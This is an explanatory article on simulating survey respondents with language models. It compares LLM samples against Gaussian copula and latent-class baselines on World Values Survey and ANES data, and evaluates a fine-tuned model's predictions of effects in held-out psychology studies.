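A gap of 1 means the generated sample comes as close to hard-to-match people as another human sample would. A gap of 1.27 means the distance is 27% greater. The gap keeps growing as the generated sample moves further away, whereas Xiao and colleagues' coverage only counts near matches.

Kumagae and Kaneko divided American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies into groups, such as women in their thirties, and compared 100 generated respondents with 100 real ones in each group. For each question, the model received the group's attributes and up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

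They also built samples without a language model. The simplest drew each answer independently from the human shares for that question. A latent class model first assigned each respondent to one of two types, with different shares for each. The third was a Gaussian copula, which works as follows:

1. Record the share of people who gave each answer to each question.
2. Estimate how strongly each pair of questions is correlated.
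3. For each new respondent, draw one number $z_m$ per question from normal distributions with those correlations.
4. Turn each number into the answer at the same percentile of the human distribution: $y_m=F_m^{-1}(\Phi(z_m))$, where $\Phi$ gives the percentile of $z_m$ and $F_m^{-1}$ finds the answer there.

| Sample | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
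| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two latent classes | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Six LLMs with corrected answer shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six LLMs, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Without correction, all six models did worse than drawing every answer independently. Correcting the shares, with quantile mapping for ordered answers, made them do better than independent draws, so the combinations of answers they produce contain some information. The copula still did clearly better than the corrected models.

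Correct shares of each answer aren't enough, as an example with two yes-or-no questions shows. Half of the people say yes to each, and so do half of the generated respondents.

| | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| LLM with too strong a link | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Independent answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

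All three samples have the right share of each answer, so correcting the shares changes nothing. But people with mixed answers are only a third as common in the LLM's sample as they should be. A copula uses the human correlation, so it produces these people at the right rate. With 100 questions, such errors build up until some real people have no close counterpart in the LLM's sample.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents who were unusually close to some real people, but other real people were far from any respondent it produced. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano produced respondents unlike any real person.

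Generating more respondents reduced the gap slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00. Showing a model all of the simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, but never to the copula's level.

The comparison favours the copula because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they tested it on. They therefore treat it as a reference for what is possible with human data, not as a direct competitor. They also did not test fine-tuned models, which might learn more realistic combinations.

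### What a language model adds to human data

The copula's result still leaves it unclear why a researcher with enough human answers to correct a language model would use the model at all. A copula takes almost no compute to run, and drawing from the real respondents is simpler still. For estimating an average, the model increased the effective sample size by at most 14%.

A copula works only for questions people have already answered, because it needs the share of people who gave each answer and the correlations between answers. A language model can also answer new questions and use a description of a new experiment, so fine-tuning it on human answers to old questions might improve its answers to new ones. Testing this requires holding out whole questions or studies, as *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* does.

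The paper fine-tunes an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the rebuilt samples from the 63 studies, along with other data on personality and behaviour. Respondents in the same experimental condition share a prompt but give different answers, so the model learns a distribution of answers instead of a single best reply. The next table shows how it did on 15 other studies, for which it had no human results.

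| | Fine-tuned model | Same model before fine-tuning | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in Cohen's $d$ | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.25–3.90 |

Its effects also went in the right direction 90.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% to 83.3% for the other four models. It correctly showed no significant effect in 14 of the cases where people had shown none, compared with 2 to 5 for the others. But it also missed more real effects, reproducing 20 where the others reproduced 29 to 31. It matched the human result on significance in 34 of 53 tests, within the other models' range of 32 to 36. Restoring the spread made effect sizes far more realistic but didn't improve the model's predictions of which effects would be significant.

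The test studies may not have been entirely new to the model, either. Judging by their labels, 8 of the 15 come from articles that also supplied training studies. For example, the model was trained on study 6b of one article and tested on study 6a. A stricter test would hold out whole articles. It would also compare complete sets of answers, because the table reports errors in averages and standard deviations, and a sample can match those even if it contains combinations of answers that no real person gives.
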